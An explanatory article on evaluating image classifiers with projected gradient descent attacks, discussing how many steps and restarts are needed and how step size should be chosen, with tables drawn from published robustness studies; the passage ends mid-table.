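# How many steps and restarts a reliable gradient attack needs, and how its step size should change

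## How a projected gradient attack works and what its settings control

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for finding small changes to an input that make a trained classifier misclassify it. Researchers mostly use it to test classifiers. They run it on a set of test images and report the share that the classifier still gets right. This share depends on both the classifier and the attack's settings, which include the number of steps, the number of restarts from a new point, and the size of each step. Weak settings make a fragile classifier look robust, and researchers disagree about how strong the settings need to be.

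### Loss, limit and robust accuracy

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each class, such as 90% cat and 6% dog. The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the true label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the input gradient, which has one entry per pixel and measures how the loss responds to each. A large positive entry means that the loss rises quickly as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes all the entries in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

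The perturbation limit ε caps how much the attacker can change any one pixel, because a big enough change would turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. The allowed region is therefore a box around the original image (with two pixels, a square), and any input inside it that the classifier gets wrong is an adversarial example. Ordinary digital images store 256 brightness levels per pixel and colour, so a limit of 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight levels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified a limit of this kind by the precision of the data: a classifier has no good reason to change its answer over differences too small for the sensor to record. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, acknowledge that such limits match real threats poorly, but value them because they are exact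 enough to test against.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack. It is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because an adversarial example proves that the classifier is not robust on that input, but PGD can miss examples that exist. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of one network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network's accuracy was 95.6% under a single-step attack and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack in the paper. Its true worst-case accuracy on those digits is therefore at most 89.3%, and the experiment doesn't establish a lower bound.

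Guaranteeing a minimum accuracy under attack requires a proof. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* compares methods by how each one finds or bounds the highest loss anywhere in the box of allowed perturbations. Gradient search finds a loss that an attacker can reach, so the highest loss is at least that large. Convex relaxation replaces the network with an easier problem and gives a value that no attacker can exceed. This upper bound on the loss gives a lower bound on the accuracy. Exact combinatorial search finds the highest loss itself, but Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that verifying even modestly sized networks was often computationally intractable, which is why so much of the evidence about robustness comes from attacks.

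### From one step to many

The simplest gradient attack takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label and $L$ the loss. Every pixel moves by the full ε, up if its gradient entry is positive and down if it is negative. The step ignores the size of the entries because the limit applies to each pixel separately. Suppose the loss were a linear function of the pixels. Each pixel would then add its own contribution, and moving one pixel less would not allow another to move more, so the loss would rise most when every pixel moved by the full ε. With $n$ pixels and an average absolute gradient entry of $m$, the increase is ε·$m$·$n$, which is large for an image with thousands of pixels even when ε is tiny.

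FGSM is exact for a linear classifier, meaning that no attack within the limit does better. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, one step with ε = 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% on clean digits to 99%.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, and a gradient computed at the original image may be misleading by the time the pixels have moved the full distance. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps, recomputed the gradient after each one, and clipped every pixel back into its allowed range. PGD as Mądry and colleagues use it is nearly the same procedure, begun from a random point. One step of it reads:

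$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

The step size η sets how far each pixel moves in one step. Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest allowed point. For a per-pixel limit, the projection clips any pixel that has passed its limit back to that limit and leaves the rest unchanged. Clipping also keeps pixels within the valid brightness range.

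For example, if an image has two pixels with values 0.50 and 0.20, and ε = 0.10, the first pixel can range from 0.40 to 0.60 and the second from 0.10 to 0.30. Suppose η = 0.04 and the attack has reached (0.57, 0.17), where the gradient is (0.9, −0.02). The gradient's signs are plus and minus, so the step adds 0.04 to the first value and subtracts 0.04 from the second, giving (0.61, 0.13). The first value is now over its limit, so projection returns it to 0.60, and the new point is (0.60, 0.13).

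Judging by the gradient, the loss has risen by about 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.04, or 0.028, nearly all of it due to the first pixel. The second pixel moved further, even though the loss is 45 times less sensitive to it. The attack now computes a new gradient. The first pixel stays at its limit if its gradient entry is still positive, and steps back to 0.56 if the entry has turned negative.

A run from one starting point climbs towards one high point of the loss, but there may be higher ones elsewhere in the box. Testers therefore add restarts, which are further runs from new random points, and keep the best result for each image. An image counts as robust only if every run fails to fool the model on it, so extra runs can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it. If two runs each fool the model on 50 of 100 images, together they may have fooled it on anywhere from 50 to 100, and the total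 can't be worked out from the two averages.

The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that it accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack picks one wrong class and makes the classifier more confident of it by lowering the loss for that class, so the plus sign before η becomes a minus. Kurakin and colleagues wanted targeted attacks because ImageNet, a large photo dataset, has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Untargeted attacks should in theory be easier, but Carlini and colleagues point out that trying every wrong class in turn sometimes works better in practice, since reducing confidence in the right class is a different search from increasing confidence in a particular wrong one.

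Developers also use attacks in adversarial training, generating adversarial examples against the network as it learns and training it to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean images and their FGSM versions equal weight, and the network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues framed adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which the goal is to find the weights that minimise the highest loss an attacker can reach inside each box. They used PGD as the attacker. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, they ran seven steps for each training image. They saw no need for restarts during training because an image gets a new random start each time it is reused.

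Training against a weak attack such as FGSM can leave a network with gradients that point in useless directions near the training images, so that FGSM fails even though adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking, and defences can also cause it in other ways, for instance by using layers that have no useful derivative. A masked model scores well against gradient attacks because its gradients are uninformative rather than because it is robust. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε had no robustness against PGD.

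### How far the steps can reach

Since the update uses only signs, every step moves a pixel by exactly η unless clipping shortens the move or the gradient entry is zero. A run that starts from the original image, at the centre of the box, therefore needs at least ε/η steps to reach the edge, and crossing from one edge to the opposite one takes 2ε/η steps. With ε = 8/255 and η = 2/255, these are 4 and 8 steps.

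Reaching the edge matters because a loss that is close to linear has its highest value at a corner of the box. A run whose steps add up to less than ε can't get there, so it is effectively an attack with a smaller limit than the one the tester reports. The number of steps needed to cross the box matters when starts are random, because some pixels will begin near the wrong edge. Both counts are minimums because they assume that a pixel keeps moving in the same direction. Each step in the wrong direction adds two to the count, the step itself and the one that reverses it. Carlini and colleagues give the same proportions as a rule of thumb for the number of steps an attack needs in practice, which grows with ε and shrinks as η grows.

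| Attack | ε | η | Steps taken | Steps to reach the edge | Steps to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 1/255 | 20 | 16 | 32 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, training | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, testing | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 4 | 8 |

Kurakin and colleagues chose enough steps to reach the edge of the allowed box, but few enough to keep the experiments practical to run. The seven-step training attack on CIFAR-10 can move a pixel up to 14 brightness levels in a box 16 levels wide, so a pixel that starts less than two levels from one edge can't reach the other.

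Two papers on security software show what happens when the number of steps times the step size is too small. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, attacked small neural networks that detect phishing sites and network intrusions. The inputs were tables of numerical features, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and ε capped the change to any one feature. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, which add up to at most 0.1 per feature, while ε went up to 0.3. On the phishing data at ε = 0.3, one FGSM step cut accuracy from about 0.91 to 0.30, while ten PGD steps left it near 0.72.

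An iterative attack should not lose to a single step, and Carlini and colleagues had already warned that when it does, the iterative attack is often at fault. Reviewers of the first paper also found the result odd. In a follow-up, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, kept the ten steps and varied their size. They scored each attack by the classifier's average accuracy as ε goes from 0 to 0.3, so a higher score means a weaker attack. On the intrusion data, FGSM scored 0.713 and PGD scored as follows:

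| Step size η | Distance covered in ten steps | Average accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD beats FGSM in exactly the two rows where ten steps can cover the full 0.3. The original attack took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10. Six of the ten values of ε in the experiment are larger than that, and for those the attack could not reach the edge of the allowed range. At ε = 0.3 it could get only a third of the way. The paper wrongly gives the total of the ten steps as 0.30 and attributes the poor result to clipping at small values of ε. Clipping can't explain it, because a feature that overshoots is put back on the edge, which is where FGSM would have put it.

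The paper proposes setting η to ε divided by the number of steps. This is an improvement, but a feature can then move the full ε only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. The attack's limited reach may not have been its only problem. The first paper reports an average accuracy of 0.92 under PGD for an adversarially trained intrusion detector that scored 0.73 with no attack, and a working attack does not make a classifier more accurate.

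Steps can also be too large. When η is 2ε or more, every step moves each pixel to one edge of its allowed range, so the attack visits only corners of the box. If the loss is highest somewhere inside the box, the attack jumps back and forth over that point, because a sign step stays the same length even where the loss is nearly flat. One remedy is to start with large steps and shorten them during the run, as Auto-PGD does by halving η when progress slows. Large steps did no visible harm on the intrusion data, which suggests that the loss of those small networks was close to linear within the box.

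### What a test costs

The natural unit of cost is one forward and one backward pass for one image, which is what a single step takes. The total is

$$\text{cost} = \text{inputs} \times \text{steps} \times \text{restarts} \times \text{targets}$$

The number of restarts includes the first run, and an untargeted attack counts as one target. The heaviest MNIST attack of Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps and 20 restarts, which on 10,000 images comes to 10,000 × 100 × 20 × 1, or 20 million units. On the same images, FGSM takes 10,000 units and a single 40-step run takes 400,000. Running the heavy attack once for each of the nine wrong digits would take 180 million. At 5,000 units a second, FGSM would take two seconds, the 20-million-unit attack a little over an hour, and the fully targeted version ten hours.

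These totals are upper limits, since a tester can drop an image as soon as one run has fooled it. Doing so saves nearly all the computation on an undefended network but little on a robust one. If accuracy under attack is 89.3%, 8,930 of the 10,000 images still go through all 2,000 steps. A tester could also divide the 2,000 steps per image into two runs of 1,000, or into nine runs of about 220, each targeting a different wrong class. These attacks take about the same amount of computation but may fool different images.

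## The view that short attacks suffice because the loss levels off

Mądry and colleagues made the original case for short attacks in 2017. They found that the loss levels off after a small number of PGD steps, at about the same value wherever the attack starts. If this holds generally, most of the computation in a test with many steps and restarts is wasted. Short attacks also make adversarial training practical, because with seven attack steps, each update of the weights takes about eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

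### The landscape experiment

Researchers had no obvious reason to expect this, since a run can stop at a poor local maximum, a point from which every small move lowers the loss. Earlier researchers had concluded that the search was intractable and used a linear approximation of the loss instead, which leads to FGSM.

Mądry and colleagues tried the search anyway, using test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attacked each image on two networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. In one experiment, they ran PGD 20 times on the same image from random points in the box and recorded the loss at every step. The loss rose fairly steadily and soon levelled off, and its values stayed close across runs, especially on CIFAR-10. In another experiment, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset, continuing each run until its loss levelled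 off. For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range and had no outliers. They were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

The absence of outliers is strong evidence about those images. If 100,000 random starts never lead to an unusually high loss, the chance that the next one will is below 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. Another 1,000 restarts would have at most a 3% chance of finding such a point. But the experiment covered only ten images, and it would not reveal a high peak that PGD can reach from almost no starting point. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that such isolated peaks may exist but argue that other gradient methods would also have trouble finding them.

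The runs reached different maxima. Two maxima were typically about as far apart as two random points in the box (roughly two-fifths of its longest diagonal), and their perturbations were nearly at right angles. The loss dipped along the straight line between them but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The box therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of similar height, and an attacker doesn't need to find a particular one. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so FGSM, which follows that gradient, could not have found them.

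The early plateau also appears on other data. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used 20 steps of ε/4 each to attack small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. The average loss levelled off before the last step at both limits tested, ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2.

Durgule nevertheless warns against judging robustness from a loss curve, but the comparison behind the warning doesn't work because it mixes two attack sizes. Two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves under attacks with ε = 0.1, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, while their robust accuracies of 8% and 68% came from attacks with ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 their robust accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, so similar curves went with similar robustness.

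### The conjecture about first-order attacks

A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack will find much higher maxima of the loss than PGD does. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD should also withstand every other first-order attack, including future ones.

They had some evidence beyond the landscape experiment. On their adversarially trained MNIST network, a single 40-step PGD run left 93.2% accuracy, and a targeted version left 92.7%. A version using a loss devised by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which compares the true class's score with the highest score among the other classes, left 94.0%. On CIFAR-10 the Carlini–Wagner loss was again slightly weaker, leaving 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps, while ordinary PGD left 45.8% after 20. Adversarial examples made on a separately trained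 copy of the network were much weaker still.

Mądry and colleagues compare their position to that of cryptography. Cryptographers require a cipher to withstand only attackers whose computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, since an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. Mądry and colleagues limit the attacker's information rather than its computing time. They justify this by noting that practitioners solve nearly all large optimisation problems in machine learning with first-order methods.

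The analogy is loose because a limit to gradients, unlike a limit on computing time, which applies to every method, excludes some methods that need just as little computation. For example, an attacker who can evaluate the network can change pixels at random and keep the changes that help.

### Accuracy by steps and restarts

The same paper reports how far accuracy fell as the attack grew:

| Dataset and limit | Steps | Restarts | Robust accuracy |
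|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 7 | 1 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 20 | 1 | 45.8% |

On CIFAR-10, seven steps, the number the attack used in training, were clearly too few. Mądry and colleagues stopped at 20 steps because other settings did not reduce accuracy significantly further.

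The MNIST figures fit the view less well. The network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly. One 40-step run lowered accuracy by 5.6 points and the heaviest attack lowered it by 9.5, so the short run missed about four in ten of the digits that PGD could break. It may have missed some of them because a pixel needs 60 steps to cross the box with η = 0.01. But restarts also helped at 100 steps, lowering accuracy by another 2.5 points.

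This is compatible with the tightly clustered losses, because runs that end at almost the same loss can differ in whether they fool the network. A cross-entropy below 0.69 means that the true class has more than half the probability, so the classifier is right. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 means that the true class has less than a tenth, so another class must have more. Between these values, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. If nearly all of it goes to one class, the classifier is right at a loss of 0.68 and wrong at 0.70. It is therefore worth running the attack again for images near the boundary.

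Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) found in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that the MNIST network is also neither smooth nor close to linear around the test digits, and that PGD therefore needs many restarts to avoid poor local maxima. Mądry and colleagues had already found, by inspecting the weights, that the network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and that each of these only passed on a pixel's brightness above some threshold. Below the threshold the output is constant and the gradient is zero, so PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. The random start therefore partly determines which pixels an attack can use, which is probably one reason why restarts mattered so much on MNIST.

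### What theory adds

Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, set out to explain why PGD finds a maximum quickly. They proved that, under certain conditions, it reaches a point close to a local maximum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. The conditions are these:

- The network has a single hidden layer, a single output number and a smooth activation function. With $d$ inputs, the hidden layer has at least on the order of $d^{5/2}$ units.
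- The weights are random, as they are before training begins.
- The loss is the squared error, and the network's error stays above some positive minimum throughout the allowed region. (Deng and colleagues also sketch an extension to other losses, including cross-entropy.)
- The limit ε applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the allowed region is a ball, and ε is smaller than a threshold on the order of $1/(\log m)^2$, where $m$ is the number of hidden units.
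- The steps follow the gradient itself and not its sign, and η is below both ε² and a threshold of the same order as the one for ε.

With high probability, PGD then needs at most on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps to reach a point on the surface of the ball within order $\sqrt{\eta}$ of a local maximum. If η shrinks at a suitable rate after that, the run converges to that maximum.

The proof follows a run from its random start. Inside the ball the gradient never vanishes, so every step raises the loss until the run reaches the surface. There, the run can stop only where the gradient is perpendicular to the surface. Deng and colleagues show that every such point is a peak or a low point, never a saddle that rises in some directions and falls in others. They also show that a run from a random start stays away from the low points, so it can stop only at a peak.

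The theorem doesn't explain why 20 steps are enough, because a time bound that is polynomial rather than exponential can still allow a very long attack. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and $784^{5/2}$ is about 17 million hidden units, while the fully connected layer in Mądry and colleagues' network has 1,024. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, but if they were all 1, the bound on the number of steps would be at least 6 billion. The Euclidean distance ε would also have to be below 0.0036, while the box that Mądry and colleagues used allows images up to 8.4 from the original. These numbers only illustrate how the bounds scale, and PGD may well be much faster than the theorem guarantees.

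Even where the theorem applies, a local maximum need not be the worst case. Suppose the loss of a ten-class classifier has two peaks in the allowed region, one at 0.6 and another at 2.5. If a run converges to the first, the image is counted as robust because the classifier is still right there, although it is certainly wrong at the second. Deng and colleagues can rule this out only when ε is below a second threshold, where with high probability the ball's surface has just one local maximum and PGD finds the true worst case. Gradients then point in almost the same direction everywhere in the ball, so the network is nearly linear there and a single step of the full length would do nearly as well. Mądry and colleagues' experiment was very different, with many widely separated peaks.

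Deng and colleagues limit their claims to the start of adversarial training. As training goes on, the weights stop looking random and the gradient shrinks as the error approaches zero, so they expect the attack to slow down. They saw this on MNIST with a convolutional network, when they started runs at points where the attacker's loss was lowest. The runs escaped these points easily in the first few epochs but with much more difficulty after many. The theorem therefore gives testers the least support at the end of training, which is when they attack networks.

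### Later attacks on the released networks

Other people's attacks on the same networks provide a better check. Mądry and colleagues released one network for each dataset, invited attacks and recorded the scores in *MNIST challenge* (2017) and *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017). The released networks give slightly different results from those in the paper. For example, one 20-step run leaves 47.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.8% in the paper, so later attacks should be compared with the challenge figures.

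Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD's loss, step size and update rule for each network and ran it with up to 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts. They also tried changing the loss between restarts. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) applied AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks.

| Attack | Steps × restarts | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
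|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 100 × 1 / 20 × 1 | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| PGD with restarts | 100 × 50 / 20 × 10 | 89.62% | 45.21% |
| Tuned PGD (Gowal and colleagues) | 100 × 50 / 20 × 10 | 89.03% | 45.18% |
| Tuned PGD (Gowal and colleagues) | 1,000 × 1,800 / 1,000 × 180 | 88.21% | 44.51% |
| PGD with changing loss (Gowal and colleagues) | 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000 × 200 | 88.36% | 44.03% |
| AutoAttack (Croce and Hein) | four attacks | 88.50% | 44.04% |

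Where the second column has two entries, the first is for MNIST and the second for CIFAR-10.

The evidence largely supports Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues used 900 times as many steps per image to lower accuracy from 45.18% to 44.51%. On MNIST, 360 times as many steps lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. The lowest score in the MNIST challenge, from August 2021, is 88.00%, only 1.6 points below the 2017 figure with 50 restarts. On CIFAR-10, two very different attacks ended within 0.01 points of each other, which is one image in 10,000. This doesn't prove that nothing remains to be found, but such close agreement would be unlikely if a lot did.

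A tester needs several runs even if the loss levels off early in each one. One 20-step run on CIFAR-10 overestimated robust accuracy by at least 3.0 points, and using ten restarts removed more than half of that error. On MNIST, one 100-step run overestimated it by at least 4.5 points.

On MNIST, AutoAttack did well almost entirely because of Square Attack, a component that searches at random without using gradients. Croce and Hein report that Square Attack alone brought accuracy down to 88.56% with 5,000 evaluations of the network per image, while none of the three gradient-based components got below 90.57%. PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts uses the same number of evaluations, plus a gradient computation for each, and reached only 89.62%. These results don't strictly contradict the conjecture about first-order attacks, since it covers only gradient attacks and the longest PGD attacks did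 reach lower figures. But Mądry and colleagues had expected their networks to hold up better against attackers without gradients, and on MNIST an attacker with a modest computational budget does better without using them.

An error of three points is small enough for telling an adversarially trained network from a normally trained one, but too large for ranking good defences. In the 2017 paper, 20 steps of PGD left a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with 3.5% accuracy and the adversarially trained one with 45.8%, and no later attack has come close to eliminating that difference. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists its top CIFAR-10 model at 73.71% and the next at 73.10%, a difference about a fifth as large as the error of the single short run on the 2017 network.

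These two networks may also be unusually easy to test. Short attacks have done far worse on some other models, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) states that an accurate estimate may require thousands of steps.

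## The view that attacks need many steps, many restarts and tuned step sizes

Many defences behave differently from the two networks that Mądry and colleagues released. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers had quickly broken most published defences, and warned that default attack settings, tuned on old defences, may fail on a new one. They recommend long attacks from several starting points, with settings chosen for the model under test. Mądry, Goodfellow and Kurakin are among the co-authors, so the 2019 paper does not come from an opposing camp. It advises testers on what to assume about an unfamiliar network, whereas the 2017 paper reported what worked on particular ones.

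### Checking that an attack is long enough

Carlini and colleagues advise testers to choose the number of steps by experiment. The tester plots the attack's success rate against the number of steps on at least a few inputs, adding steps until the curve levels off. The tester then doubles that number and checks that the longer attack fools no more inputs. The 40-step attack on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network would probably fail this check, since 100 steps lowered accuracy by another 1.4 points.

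For ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect gradient attacks with a step size of 1 (presumably one brightness level) to converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. A pixel can cross its allowed range in 16 such steps, so most of the steps are there to allow for changes of direction. They add that ten or more random starting points have proved effective, and they advise choosing the stronger setting when in doubt. They think a very short attack can be adequate but takes more care to get right.

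They also argue that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. At 5,000 passes a second, 100 steps take 0.02 seconds per image and 1,000 take 0.2 seconds, so a defence that survives only the shorter attack gives little practical protection. This argument doesn't carry over to adversarial training, where the developer has to run the attack again each time the network trains on an image. Testers also need more computation than attackers, who may need to fool the model on only one image. A test with 1,000 steps and ten runs on each of 10,000 images would take about five and a half hours at the same speed, and far longer on a large network. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* describes the computation needed for tests with 1,000 or more steps as exorbitant.

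Researchers still differ in how many steps and restarts they use. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a variant of adversarial training, reports that adding steps or restarts lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly. Durgule chose 20 steps and three restarts.

Carlini and colleagues say that passing their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a defence to work. They expect some worthless defences to pass every item, and they point out that Mądry and colleagues' defence, one of the strongest known at the time, does not pass them all.

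### An attack that needed a million steps

Carlini and colleagues mention that a gradient attack has sometimes needed a million steps. Their example is from *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018), in which Qian and Wegman attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had released. Qian and Wegman limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 3, instead of limiting the change to each pixel. They used an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. An image counts as robust if the smallest perturbation found is longer than the limit.

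| Maximum number of steps | Mądry and colleagues' network | Qian and Wegman's network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 1,000 | 51.5% | 20.3% |
| 10,000 | 16.0% | 20.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.6% | 20.1% |

After 1,000 steps on one handwritten 0, the attack had found a perturbation that made the network read the digit as a 5. Its length was 4.4, which was over the limit, so a tester who stopped there would have counted the digit as robust. After 10,000 steps, the attack had found a perturbation of length 2.1.

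The table also shows a weakness in the doubling test. Between 100,000 and a million steps, accuracy fell by 2.2 points, or about 0.7 points for each doubling. With 100 images, doubling the steps would change the result for less than one image on average, so a tester would probably conclude that the attack had converged. The tester needs either many more images or a much larger increase in steps to detect such a slow decline.

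Qian and Wegman suspect that adversarial training gave this network little real protection at a distance of 3 and only made adversarial examples harder to find. They designed their own network so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. If the highest class score leads the next by $g$, no perturbation shorter than $g/2$ can change the answer. They attribute the level figures in the right-hand column to this guarantee. But the average lead on MNIST was 2.8, which guarantees protection only up to a distance of 1.4, so the guarantee probably doesn't account for all of the 20.1%.

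This is a poor example of a defence failing against the attacks it was designed to withstand, since Mądry and colleagues trained the network against a limit on each pixel. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack breaks a defence only if it respects the limit that the defence claims to withstand. The zero gradients caused by the network's first layer probably slow this attack as well. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, with a length limit of 1.5, accuracy was 13.9% after 100 steps, 9.4% after 1,000 and 9.0% after 10,000. The attack therefore needs more than 100 steps on both networks, but the need for a million seems peculiar to one of them.

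### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

A better-known defence failed under the limit it was claimed to withstand. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks on clean images and adversarial versions of them, and penalised any difference between the two sets of logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks with ε = 16/255, compared with 3.9% for their adversarial training without the penalty. This was the lowest accuracy under any of their eight attacks, but none of the attacks took more than ten steps, and no step was larger than 2/255. Ten such steps can move a pixel 20 brightness levels, which is enough to go from the centre of the allowed range to its edge (16 levels) but not from one edge to the other (32).

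Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Using the evaluation code that came with it, they found that raising the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. With a random target class for each image, the attack reduced accuracy to 0.6%, and the network assigned 98.6% of images to their target class. An untargeted version reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

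Engstrom and colleagues found that the attack generally needed more steps on the network trained with logit pairing than on an ordinarily trained one, but both networks ended with roughly 0% accuracy at ε = 16/255. When they plotted the loss around test images, they found that logit pairing sometimes lowered the loss close to the image and made the surrounding surface bumpier. On such a surface, an attack's first steps raise the loss little, and the attack may change direction many times before it reaches a higher loss.

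The fall from 27.9% to 0.6% doesn't measure the effect of extra steps alone, because the two figures come from different networks. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the 0.6% result, but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from models they had not released. Those models may have been more robust.

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, made that less likely. They trained a network with logit pairing on ImageNet, following the published settings, and its accuracy was 38.1% against a ten-step attack and 2.1% against a 2,000-step one. They then changed the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the network and other settings one at a time. When the training attack had ten steps, accuracy stayed between 38% and 50% against ten steps and between 0.7% and 3.3% against 2,000. Accuracy against 2,000 steps rose to 23.0% when the training attack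 had 30 steps.

Part of the gap between the two tests may come from how far the attack could move each pixel, rather than from a bumpy loss. Xie and Yuille usually used a step size of 1/255, so ten steps could move a pixel by at most 10 levels when the limit was 16. But this can't explain the whole decline under longer attacks. A pixel can cross the entire allowed range in 32 steps of this size, and accuracy was still falling between 500 and 2,000 steps for the networks that Xie and Yuille trained partly on clean images.

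They also compared ways of mixing clean and adversarial images. The next table gives accuracy against the 2,000-step attack for networks trained with attacks of different lengths:

| Attack steps in training | Adversarial images only | Clean and adversarial images | Clean and adversarial images, with logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
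| 5 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

A network trained with a short attack can therefore still be robust. With five steps in the training attack instead of 30, the first group lost only 3.3 points, but the other two lost nearly all their robustness. Xie and Yuille also plotted accuracy against attack length from ten to 2,000 steps, and accuracy levelled off only for the network trained purely on adversarial images. The figures of 20.9% and 23.0% would probably drop further under a longer attack.

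Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales a network's internal values using averages over a batch of images. Clean and adversarial images have different averages, so averages over a mixture fit neither kind well. When Xie and Yuille kept separate averages for each kind, accuracy for mixed training rose from 20.9% to 38.3%. With a layer that normalises each image separately, accuracy was 39.5% after 500 attack steps and 39.0% after 2,000. They did not see the problem at ε = 8/255, so a developer who tested only at that smaller limit would have missed it.

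### Step size and restarts

Steps alone were not enough to expose two cheaper defences from the same paper by Kannan and colleagues. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Neither requires adversarial examples during training. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own versions, because no official ones were available, and attacked them on 1,000 MNIST test digits with ε = 0.3:

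| Training method | Default: 40 steps, η = 0.01, one run | 200 steps, η ≈ 0.2, one run | 200 steps, η ≈ 0.2, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training only | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

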